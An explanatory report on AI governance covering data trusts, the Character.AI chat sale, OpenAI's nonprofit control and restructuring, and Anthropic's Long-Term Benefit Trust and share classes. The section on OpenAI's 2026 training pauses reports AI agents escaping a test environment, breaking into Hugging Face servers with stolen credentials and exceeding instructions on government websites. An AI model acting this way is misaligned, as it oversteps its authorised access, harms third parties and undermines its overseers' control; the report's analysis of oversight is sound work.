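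The trial closest to AI training took place at the Serpentine, a London gallery. For a 2024 exhibition, the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst recorded 15 community choirs across Britain and used the recordings to train AI models that sing. The gallery set up a data trust experiment so that the singers could decide collectively how others might use the recordings later. The singers had real power because nobody else had the recordings and they could set terms before anyone trained a model. However, the gallery wanted them to have that power, whereas a commercial developer might have recorded other choirs instead.

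Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021) surveyed 45 people who ran data-sharing projects or worked on related topics. Many projects performed some of a data trust's functions, but performing all of them remained difficult. The report uses Driver's Seat and MIDATA as case studies of putting people in charge of their data, although neither is legally a trust. Respondents were generally optimistic about data trusts, but their optimism is weak evidence because they had chosen to work in the field.

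### How much a refusal would cost a developer

A developer will pay no more for data than it would lose by using the best alternative. Suppose again that a set of medical records would bring it $50 million. If artificial records would bring in $40 million and cost $5 million to make, the developer can earn $35 million without the real ones. It will therefore pay at most $15 million for the real records, and would lose no more than that if it were refused them.

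Developers have very good alternatives to a trust's ordinary text. They have already trained models on much of the public internet, so withdrawing a page now comes too late. They can also scrape similar pages that no trust controls, or use models to generate synthetic training data. Synthetic data works especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

Withholding a small share of a model's training data has little effect, even if the developer cannot replace it. Suppose the part of the model's error that more data could remove is inversely proportional to the amount of data raised to the power 0.3. Losing a random 1% of the data then increases that part of the error by about 0.3%, while losing half increases it by 23%. A trust for general web text would therefore need an enormous membership to have much bargaining power. A trust for rare data, such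 as the medical histories of people with an unusual disease, could have considerable power with a few thousand members.

Copyright could strengthen the writers' position by making scraping more expensive, but American courts have not settled whether developers need permission to train on published work. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Two days later another judge in the same court ruled for Meta, but suggested that authors with better evidence of damage to their sales could win similar cases. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics its models had memorised.

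Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the authors' case. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but the settlement did not require it to destroy any models. The payment was large for a copyright case but only about 1% of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by Mowshowitz's later count. It compensated authors for past copying but gave them no say over future models.

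Antitrust law may also make it difficult for authors to bargain together. American law generally forbids independent sellers to agree on a price, and a data trust that negotiated for thousands of competing writers could look like a cartel. Two large American societies have licensed music for songwriters under court-supervised antitrust agreements since 1941, so collective licensing is possible, but a new organisation could not assume it would get the same treatment.

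### The case for data equity

RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) proposes "data equity", a share in the ownership of a model for the people whose work trains it. The group, which campaigns for new forms of ownership, took the idea partly from an internal 2021 Anthropic memo that became public in a lawsuit brought by authors. The memo suggested treating a trained model as a kind of company in which contributors hold equity in proportion to their contribution. Notes in its margins show that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the idea seriously but expected a great deal of "mutual acrimony" before anyone adopted it.

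RadicalxChange says no AI company has adopted the idea or publicly proposed it. One reason it gives is that a company that paid for data would be at a disadvantage against competitors that trained on the same material for free. The other is that antitrust law prevents, or at least deters, contributors from organising to demand payment from all developers at once. It therefore wants Congress to let qualifying groups of rights holders negotiate jointly, with binding arbitration if the talks stall. Congress gave farm cooperatives a similar antitrust exemption in 1922, and the Trump administration now recommends one for rights holders in its framework for AI legislation.

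AI companies object that working out what each contribution is worth would cost more than the data. RadicalxChange cites a paper by the economist Glen Weyl and the computer scientist Raul Castro Fernandez, who argue that rough estimates are enough. Developers already know how much of each kind of data they used and how performance improves with more data. They could use the performance improvement to estimate how much money to share out, and the amount of each kind of data to decide how to divide it between kinds of contributors.

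RadicalxChange's explanation of why the market has failed is convincing but incomplete, because permission to bargain doesn't by itself give anyone bargaining power. If courts decide that training is fair use, developers can leave the talks and keep scraping. Arbitration would then matter more than the antitrust exemption, because it could force developers to pay for what they would otherwise take for free.

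Data equity would also do more to share profits than to make developers accountable. If 100 million contributors together held 1% of a $1 trillion developer, each would have a stake worth $100. RadicalxChange doesn't explain what votes would come with the shares, and contributors would gain financially if the developer released a model sooner. Participants in the discussion behind its essay similarly worried that, with wider public ownership, people who earn money from owning AI might stop objecting to how companies use it.

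### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Users of Character.AI, a service for talking with AI characters, had no trustee to bargain for them when the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The company offered its users' chats for sale along with its brand, apps and models. According to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026), the proposed sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. In some chats, people discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists.

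Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. But a Justice Department office called the policy "ambiguous" and thought it suggested that the company could sell at least some chats (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The first contract with the buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without further consent from anyone. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that Character.AI's privacy assurances in that contract would lapse once the sale closed.

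The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, warning that the buyer would have no duty to honour users' requests to delete their data (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). At the states' urging, the court had ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to examine the sale.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. According to Character.AI's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the sale no longer included the accounts and data of users under 18. The company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer and said that the chats were moving so that users could keep their accounts. The court had scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

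Adult users could still delete their accounts before the sale (Bradbury, 2026, *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale*). Otherwise, their chats would go to the new owner if the court approved. Users had no practical way to negotiate better terms. The whole platform sold for less than $2 per American account, so hiring a lawyer over a single chat history would hardly have been worthwhile.

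A trustee acting for millions of users could have afforded one. It could also have negotiated protections years earlier, when Character.AI was growing and wanted users' trust. The strongest arrangement would have been for the trust to store the chats itself and give the company only permission to use them, which is the most the company could then have sold. A promise in a contract would have been weaker, because people with claims against a bankrupt company often recover little.

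Even that trustee would have struggled to protect what the models had already learned. Character.AI's models were part of the sale, and Jones (2026) asked the court, in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, to delay the sale until it knew whether the company had built them on data it had no right to use. A regulator can sometimes do more than a trustee. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent.

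### What trustees of data could not stop

Trustees have the most power before training begins, when a developer still needs their data. They could insist that the developer use the data only for medical research, or let outsiders test any model trained on it. A trust that held detailed records of experiments with dangerous viruses could protect the public more directly by refusing to supply them, since the records might be hard to replace.

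A developer usually finds out what a model can do only after training it. By then, the trustees can withhold little except new data for the next model. They can't stop the developer from training on other data, and they can block a release only if their contract gives them that right. Internal use is even harder to control. If a developer uses a model only for its own research, outsiders never see the output and are unlikely to notice if the developer breaks the terms.

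Data trustees owe loyalty to the people whose data they hold, not to everyone a model might harm. If a developer offered those people a large payment for data that would make its model more dangerous to others, the trustees could find it hard to refuse unless the trust's terms required them to consider others too.

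## OpenAI's record, from capped profit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI's nonprofit board has far more power than a data trustee, because it can replace the company's directors and halt the release of a finished model. A nonprofit has controlled OpenAI since 2015. From 2019 to 2025 it ran a commercial company that capped investors' returns. Since then it has appointed the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), which has no such cap.

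### How the profit cap worked

OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations, but by 2019 it wanted more computing power than donors would pay for. It set up a commercial company, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money while the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get everything above that. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors.

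A 100-fold cap is very loose. Suppose an investor pays $10 million for 1% of the company's profits. The cap limits the investor to $1 billion, which a 1% share doesn't reach until the company has paid out $100 billion in total. Until then, the investor earns the same as an uncapped investor would.

More generally, if an investor pays I for a fraction s of the profits, with a cap of m times the investment, the cap takes effect once total payouts reach

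m × I / s

The purchase values the whole company at I / s, here $1 billion. The cap takes effect when total payouts reach m times that valuation, so a cap with a lower multiple can be looser if the investor bought in at a much higher valuation. Fortune reported in January 2023 that Microsoft could earn about $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion, roughly a sevenfold cap. For someone who bought in at a valuation of $86 billion, a sevenfold cap would have taken effect only after total payouts of about $600 billion.

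OpenAI later loosened the caps further. The Economist reported in 2023 that they would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold cap becomes a 1,000-fold cap in about 13 years, and investors would reach it only if the company grew faster than 20% a year for a long time.

In principle, a cap can make investors more careful. Suppose the company can choose between a safe plan that pays out $90 billion and a gamble with a 10% chance of paying out $1 trillion and a 90% chance of paying nothing. Without a cap, an investor with a 1% share expects $900 million from the safe plan and $1 billion from the gamble, so prefers the gamble. With a cap of $1 billion on that investor's return, the expected payout from the gamble falls to $100 million, while the safe plan still pays $900 million.

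OpenAI never got near sums like these. It was losing money when it dropped the caps, so its investors had the same reasons to hurry as those in any other start-up. Staff and investors could also sell their stakes at a profit long before the company paid anything out.

OpenAI had separate rules for control. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

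### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023 the nonprofit had six directors. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. A majority could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval, and the directors chose their own successors. They owed loyalty to the nonprofit's mission. Investors had signed documents advising them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat.

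On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the directors to bring Altman back. On Sunday night the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, who had run the video service Twitch, as the second interim chief executive in three days. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

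The staff letter followed on Monday. Its signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. About nine in ten employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Many of the signatories also had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. At that price, 0.01% of the company was worth about $8.6 million. The sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed.

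Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers joined the board. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

### Why the board lost

Some people concluded that the structure could never have worked. The directors controlled the company, but its value lay mostly in its staff, who could leave. Microsoft had the computers, a licence to OpenAI's technology and enough money to hire everyone. According to the New York Times, Toner told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. But destroying OpenAI would have sent the same people to do much the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit could overrule them.

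Others blame the directors, who accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave the public no example and had no permanent successor ready. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. According to OpenAI's summary of that review, the directors had acted within their discretion, but without holding a full inquiry or warning important partners. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, by contrast, had a new chair ready and explained itself publicly.

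The crisis can also be read as showing that the staff were the real check on power at OpenAI. Within days, they forced out most of a board that no shareholder could remove. But they used their power to support management against the board. The share sale gave them a personal reason to do so, and nobody knows how many would have signed without it, or how many would have left.

These explanations are compatible. With better preparation and some published evidence, the directors might have persuaded part of the staff. But Microsoft could still have hired everyone, and the share sale would still have been pending, so even a skilful board would have struggled to win without wrecking the company.

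### The plan to end nonprofit control

In September 2024 news broke that Altman planned to take control away from the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. That December, OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business while a separate nonprofit paid for charitable work in health, education and science. OpenAI argued that it could not raise enough capital under the old terms. Some investors also applied pressure directly, including SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, which could cut its planned investment if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of 2025.

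OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was registered, and California, where it was based, not to object to its restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney general, as the legal representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity". She began her review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to advise on the finances. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed for changes, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October.

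The table draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and members of two campaign groups.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the commercial company | The powers of a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors and can halt releases |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
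| Nonprofit's claim on earnings | About 2%, and everything above the caps | Shares reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26%, and a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold |
| Control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Reserved for the nonprofit | None | None beyond its other powers |

AGI roughly means AI that can do most work at least as well as people can. Under the old agreement, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI declared it had built AGI. Transformer reported that Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's models, including any AGI, until 2032, and that an expert panel must confirm any declaration of AGI.

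### What the nonprofit gave up

At the time of the restructuring, the nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion and Microsoft's 27% stake about $135 billion. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gained a much larger share of ordinary profits but gave up its claim to all profits above the caps. Whether that exchange was fair depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns.

Suppose the caps would have let investors take out a total of $1 trillion. If OpenAI pays out $500 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit gets $10 billion (2%) under the old terms and $130 billion (26%) under the new ones. If OpenAI pays out $5 trillion, the nonprofit gets $4 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion under the new ones. The nonprofit gets the same amount under either set of terms if OpenAI pays out about $1.35 trillion. The new terms are therefore better for the nonprofit unless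 OpenAI does spectacularly well, which is the case the caps were meant for.

Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation properly, because the company has not published the caps or said how many extra shares the Foundation would get under its warrant. The warrant gives the Foundation a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. According to Transformer, Mowshowitz argued before the deal closed that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company.

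Not For Private Gain also raises concerns about how the warrant affects safety decisions. The warrant is triggered only if the share price grows by an average of about 17% a year, to a level that would value the company at around $5 trillion, assuming it issues no new shares. A long pause might therefore keep the Foundation from receiving the extra shares.

### What the attorneys general secured

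The attorneys general made 20 demands in return for not objecting, and several go well beyond PBC law. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce risks, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model meets the company's safety thresholds.

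The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Within a year, the Foundation also had to have a second director who wasn't on the company's board.

The agreements also require OpenAI's senior executives to be available to meet the attorneys general's offices every quarter, and some Foundation directors to be available twice a year. The company must give 21 days' notice before any deal that reduces the Foundation's rights, and the attorneys general can hire experts to study the deal at OpenAI's expense.

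Not For Private Gain, citing the company's certificate of incorporation, found that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors, although Transformer reported that only the Foundation can. Shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes match shareholdings and the Foundation votes against removal, they would need about 90% of the shares it doesn't hold, so Microsoft could block them by itself. The Foundation would also choose the replacements. These limits make the power of removal more useful as a warning than as a way to take over the board.

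### The case for the new structure and against it

In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, argues that the business and the mission now advance together, because the company's success makes the Foundation's shares more valuable and lets the Foundation spend more. The Foundation began with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Taylor calls the resulting structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today".

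The critics think this link between success and charity is part of the problem. Ellen Aprill, the tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". When the restructuring closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors were also directors of the company. Most of them would therefore have lost their own seats on the company's board if they had dismissed it for neglecting safety.

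Not For Private Gain adds that the rule putting the mission first covers only safety and security. It doesn't clearly cover lobbying, for example, although a developer could do a lot of damage to the public interest by lobbying against safety laws. The committee's full powers apparently depend on an unpublished document from September 2024. A few part-time directors will struggle to oversee thousands of specialists without their own staff.

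Even so, the group called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, which is persuasive because its members still thought the restructuring was contrary to the charity's mission. The improvement also suggests that the protection came from OpenAI's legal status as a charity. OpenAI's directors and investors had been ready to accept a nonprofit with no control, and the attorneys general could demand more only because of that status.

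### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it tens of millions of dollars and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and Altman, arguing that they had used a charity's assets to build a business for private gain. He also runs a rival developer, xAI. In February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the assets the nonprofit controlled, but OpenAI's board rejected the offer.

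That bid may have helped shape the present structure. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report, published the same month, that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, partly to fend off a hostile takeover. If most of the Foundation's directors were in practice loyal to the company, such rights would mainly protect the company's managers from large shareholders.

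The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. In May the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted that finding. Musk said he would appeal. The decision left the 2025 structure in place but didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises to donors. The attorneys general remain the only outsiders who have forced OpenAI to change its plans for the nonprofit.

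### Preparing for the stock market

On the day the restructuring closed, Altman said OpenAI would probably have to go public to raise the money it needed. By August 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic listed in November, but OpenAI had not done so by early December.

A stock market listing would probably dilute the Foundation's stake. If OpenAI sold new shares equal to a tenth of the enlarged company, the stake would fall from 26% to 23.4%. The Foundation would still appoint the directors through its special share, but a daily share price would show shareholders, including staff, how much each safety decision had cost them. On the other hand, OpenAI would have to publish much more about itself.

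### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for their task (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

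OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also monitored models, using additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of what it used to run them.

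The second reason for slowing down was a new model, Astra. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. The company's safety rules then required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level but judged the safeguards good enough for release.

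OpenAI announced a second pause hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, by OpenAI's later account in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During that time OpenAI also delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its researchers' concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

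As far as the public record shows, OpenAI's management and staff made all these decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior employees recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and the Foundation's committee oversees those decisions. In August OpenAI said that its safety, security and research teams must pause a suspicious activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI didn't mention the committee in that announcement or in the one about Astra's release.

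The pauses are good evidence that a developer under heavy commercial pressure can stop and restart its most expensive work without collapsing. OpenAI said the pauses had caused "great cost and delays". But management chose when to stop and restart, after embarrassing incidents and under pressure from lawmakers. None of these cases tested whether anyone could stop managers who wanted to carry on, which accountability requires.

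They also exposed a possible gap in the 2025 agreements. The committee can review how OpenAI develops models, but the strongest measure named in the agreements is halting a release. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, before there was anything to release. The power to require "mitigation measures" may well cover stopping a training run, but this isn't explicit in the published commitments, and the company could dispute it when a decision was urgent.

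### Dismissals and doubts among the staff

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan reported that Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

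Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI models' behaviour, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI hasn't published enough to show who is right. A company that builds systems with dangerous abilities has good reason to punish leaks, but it could use the same rules against inconvenient staff. Either way, the dismissals matter to the Foundation because its committee depends on employees to report what managers leave out. The three researchers feared that the company's messages about their removal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

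The contrast with 2023 also weakens the idea that staff are a reliable check. Almost the whole workforce then supported a popular chief executive, and Microsoft offered them all jobs. Three specialists in a dispute over confidentiality had no comparable power, and the company did not change its managers or its policy because of them.

More employees may share their worries about safety. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

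Axios also reported that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, while Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. If OpenAI did keep its best models to itself, the Foundation's clearest power, which is to halt a release, would matter less.

The report relies on insiders and doesn't establish what share of the staff agree. But if even a sizeable minority do, the committee has plenty of people to ask.

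### Has the Foundation used its powers?

The OpenAI Foundation's clearest public use of its powers since the restructuring came in September 2026, when it added Paul Christiano to its own board and to the safety committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) until 2021, and later worked on testing models for the American government. He observes the company's board meetings but can't vote in them.

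Christiano joined the Foundation's board about a month before the deadline, which met the demand for a second director who was not on the company's board. Not For Private Gain had asked for a new independent director with relevant expertise, and few people seem to fit that description better. The committee now has a second member who can understand a technical safety report without relying on the managers who commissioned it.

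There is no public case of the committee halting a release or of the Foundation removing a director of the company against management's wishes. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said in late 2025 that it could ask the company to delay a release until it had dealt with certain risks. He wouldn't say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential (O'Brien, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, 2025).

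Outsiders can't tell from that silence whether the committee works well or approves everything. An effective committee could be silent because managers who expect it to object fix problems first. It may also give warnings in private, which are less likely than a public veto to start another staff revolt. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode, who helped to write Not For Private Gain's statement, told O'Brien that the commitments could be "a really big deal" or "just be the words on paper", and that nobody yet knew which.

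OpenAI could make this easier to judge without revealing anything dangerous. After each major release, the committee could say publicly whether it reviewed the model, whether it asked for changes, and whether the company made them. The attorneys general could ask for the same information at their regular meetings, and may already have done so in private.

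## Anthropic's record: a benefit corporation with an independent trust

Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee, and the Foundation owns about a quarter of that company. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, tried to make its overseers more independent. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects a majority of its board, but the trustees own no shares and are a separate body from the board.

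### The design of 2023

When Anthropic described the trust in September 2023, it was concerned with the general public, whom Hansmann's theory leaves out, because it thought AI might harm or benefit them on an unprecedented scale. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) allowed directors to consider those effects but gave them little incentive to, since only shareholders could elect, remove or sue them.

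Unlike Anthropic's other shareholders, the trust has the same purpose as the company. It is a purpose trust under Delaware law and holds a special class of stock that elects directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust would first choose one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. Anthropic also created a board seat for recent investors.

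Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the directors and the chief executive. They hold no equity, don't share in profits and are paid only for their time and service, as Anthropic explained when it announced a later appointment. They can ask the company for any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but the company may refuse in some cases, for example to keep customers' information confidential.

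Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and did not expect them to interfere in ordinary business. It wanted them, for example, to make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks before racing to release them.

The 2023 design allowed three ways of changing the trust:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
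- A large enough majority of shareholders could impose a change without the trustees' consent.

The third route is the "kill switch" that Fried and Reiter expect other companies to copy. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and argued that such designs are rarely right the first time.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the public offering raised about $81 billion before the banks used their option to buy extra shares. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after expenses.

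The listing left the company with five classes of stock, which Anthropic set out on the first page of its October filing.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General shareholder matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
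| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | The LTBT | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, not counting the banks' extra shares. Together they owned more than a quarter of the company but had no vote on who runs it. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unrelated buyer, so a buyer could gain votes that Amazon and Google lack. However, all Class A shares together can never carry more than 49.9% of the votes.

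The founders' special share is new. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve it. Just before the listing, holders of common stock elected two directors and holders of preferred stock, which private investors usually buy, elected a third, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The founders' share now decides all three seats, so investors have lost the seat that Anthropic created in 2023 to represent them.

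Lichtenberg reported that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Together the seven own roughly a tenth of the company. If they keep their pledge to give away 80% of their equity, they will own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the general vote. Each founder would still have about $4 billion of stock, so the pledge weakens the financial motive to put growth first but doesn't remove it.

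Unless a majority of the founders agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares. Four founders can therefore decide the vote while all seven remain, but two would be enough if only three were left. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

After that, ordinary shareholders would elect the three directors outside the trust's control. This would take time, because the board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article. The trust's share does not expire.

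While both special shares exist, the trust and the founders can block each other on the largest decisions. For example, the board must propose any merger or move to give up PBC status, and shareholders must then approve it. The trust elects a majority of the board, and the founders hold a majority of the shareholder votes.

### A fight over the seventh seat

According to Zinner, the trust needs an additional approval to fill one of its four board seats. The founders' share fills three other seats, so the director in the seat that needs approval casts the deciding vote when the trust's other three directors and the founders' three are on opposite sides of a vote.

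Suppose the founders want to release a model that the trustees think is dangerous. The director in the seventh seat, whom the trustees chose, sides with the founders, and the board approves the release by four votes to three. The trustees want to replace that director, who has done nothing improper. Suppose the additional approval also covers removals, and belongs first to the board's nominating committee and then to the employees, a division that is assumed here rather than reported. The dispute might then go as follows.

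1. The trustees use the Class T share to remove the director without giving a reason.
2. The nominating committee objects. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, sits on it.
3. Employees vote their Class E shares. If they support the committee, the director stays and the release goes ahead. If they support the trustees, the seat becomes vacant.
4. The six remaining directors split three to three. Under the charter in force shortly before the listing, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If that rule still applies, the release goes ahead unless the trustees can fill the seat in time, and the new director may need approval too.

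On these assumptions, the trustees lose if the founders and employees both oppose them. Mowshowitz drew the same conclusion from the filing, though he may have had a different procedure in mind. The trustees could still win if the employees sided with them, so the employees would decide the outcome.

It is hard to predict how the staff would vote. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the employees supported their chief executive while a lucrative share sale was pending, and many of Anthropic's employees now own stock that could fall in value. But the Axios report of safety fears among Anthropic's staff suggests that some would support the trustees. Voting on one director would also be a smaller step for them than threatening to resign.

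The company can influence who is in this electorate through hiring and dismissal. Rijo (2026) found, in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, that employees who join a rival lose their voting stock. This sensibly keeps competitors' staff from voting on Anthropic's affairs, but it also takes the vote away from a safety researcher who leaves for another developer in protest.

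The trustees could also use their majority to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, however, they would still have him on the board if the other founders wanted him there, because the founders could keep electing him with their share.

### Slow appointments

The trust's main power is choosing directors, and it used that power slowly. Its first choice, in May 2024, was Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent. TIME reported that month that in November 2024 the trust would gain the right to choose a majority of the board, three of its five directors. But its second choice, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, didn't join until May 2025. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, followed in February 2026. By then the board had seven seats, and a new charter gave the trust the right to fill four of them.

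The trust's directors became a majority of the board in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. That was within the promised four years but about 17 months after the date TIME had given. The majority lasted about a month, because Kreps resigned in May, probably over a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty on 7 October, according to loops. The trust's directors were then three of the remaining six, and they could not outvote the others because the chief executive could break ties. During that period, the company asked its shareholders to approve founder control.

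The trust has also been short of trustees. Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND left in December 2023, and Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for a government job. Two of the five places were then empty for more than a year, until Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, became the next trustee in June 2025. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the only one of the first five trustees who remains.

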